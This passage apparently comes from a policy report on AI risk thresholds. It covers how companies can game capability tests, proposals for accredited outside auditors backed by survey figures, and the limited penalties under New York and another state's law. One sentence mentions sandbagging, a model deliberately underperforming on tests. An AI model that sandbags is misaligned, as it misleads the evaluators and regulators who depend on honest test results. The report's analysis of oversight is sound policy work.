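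A company can also game a capability threshold by choosing an easy test or making little effort to find out what its model can do. A model may also perform worse in a test than in use, which researchers call sandbagging if it is deliberate. Replacing a probability threshold with a capability threshold therefore makes gaming harder to the extent that outsiders can repeat the tests. A company can claim to meet an undefined standard, such as "acceptable" risk, with little or no manipulation.

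The usual remedy is to separate the people who make the estimate from those who profit from it. Survey respondents wanted accredited outsiders to check whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.28), and outside verification had the highest support of any statement (1.56). The auditors would need access to the model and the assumptions behind the estimate, since most of the choices that affect the result come before the final figure. A regulator could also fix the method in advance, or require a range and apply the limit to its upper end. EPA similarly uses upper-bound estimates, though its dispute over ethylene oxide shows that the parties may then argue about which bound to use.

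Current penalties do less to discourage gaming. New York forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and experts disagree so widely about AI that a company could defend almost any estimate on those grounds. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but neither requires the framework to include a numerical risk limit, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by leaving one out.
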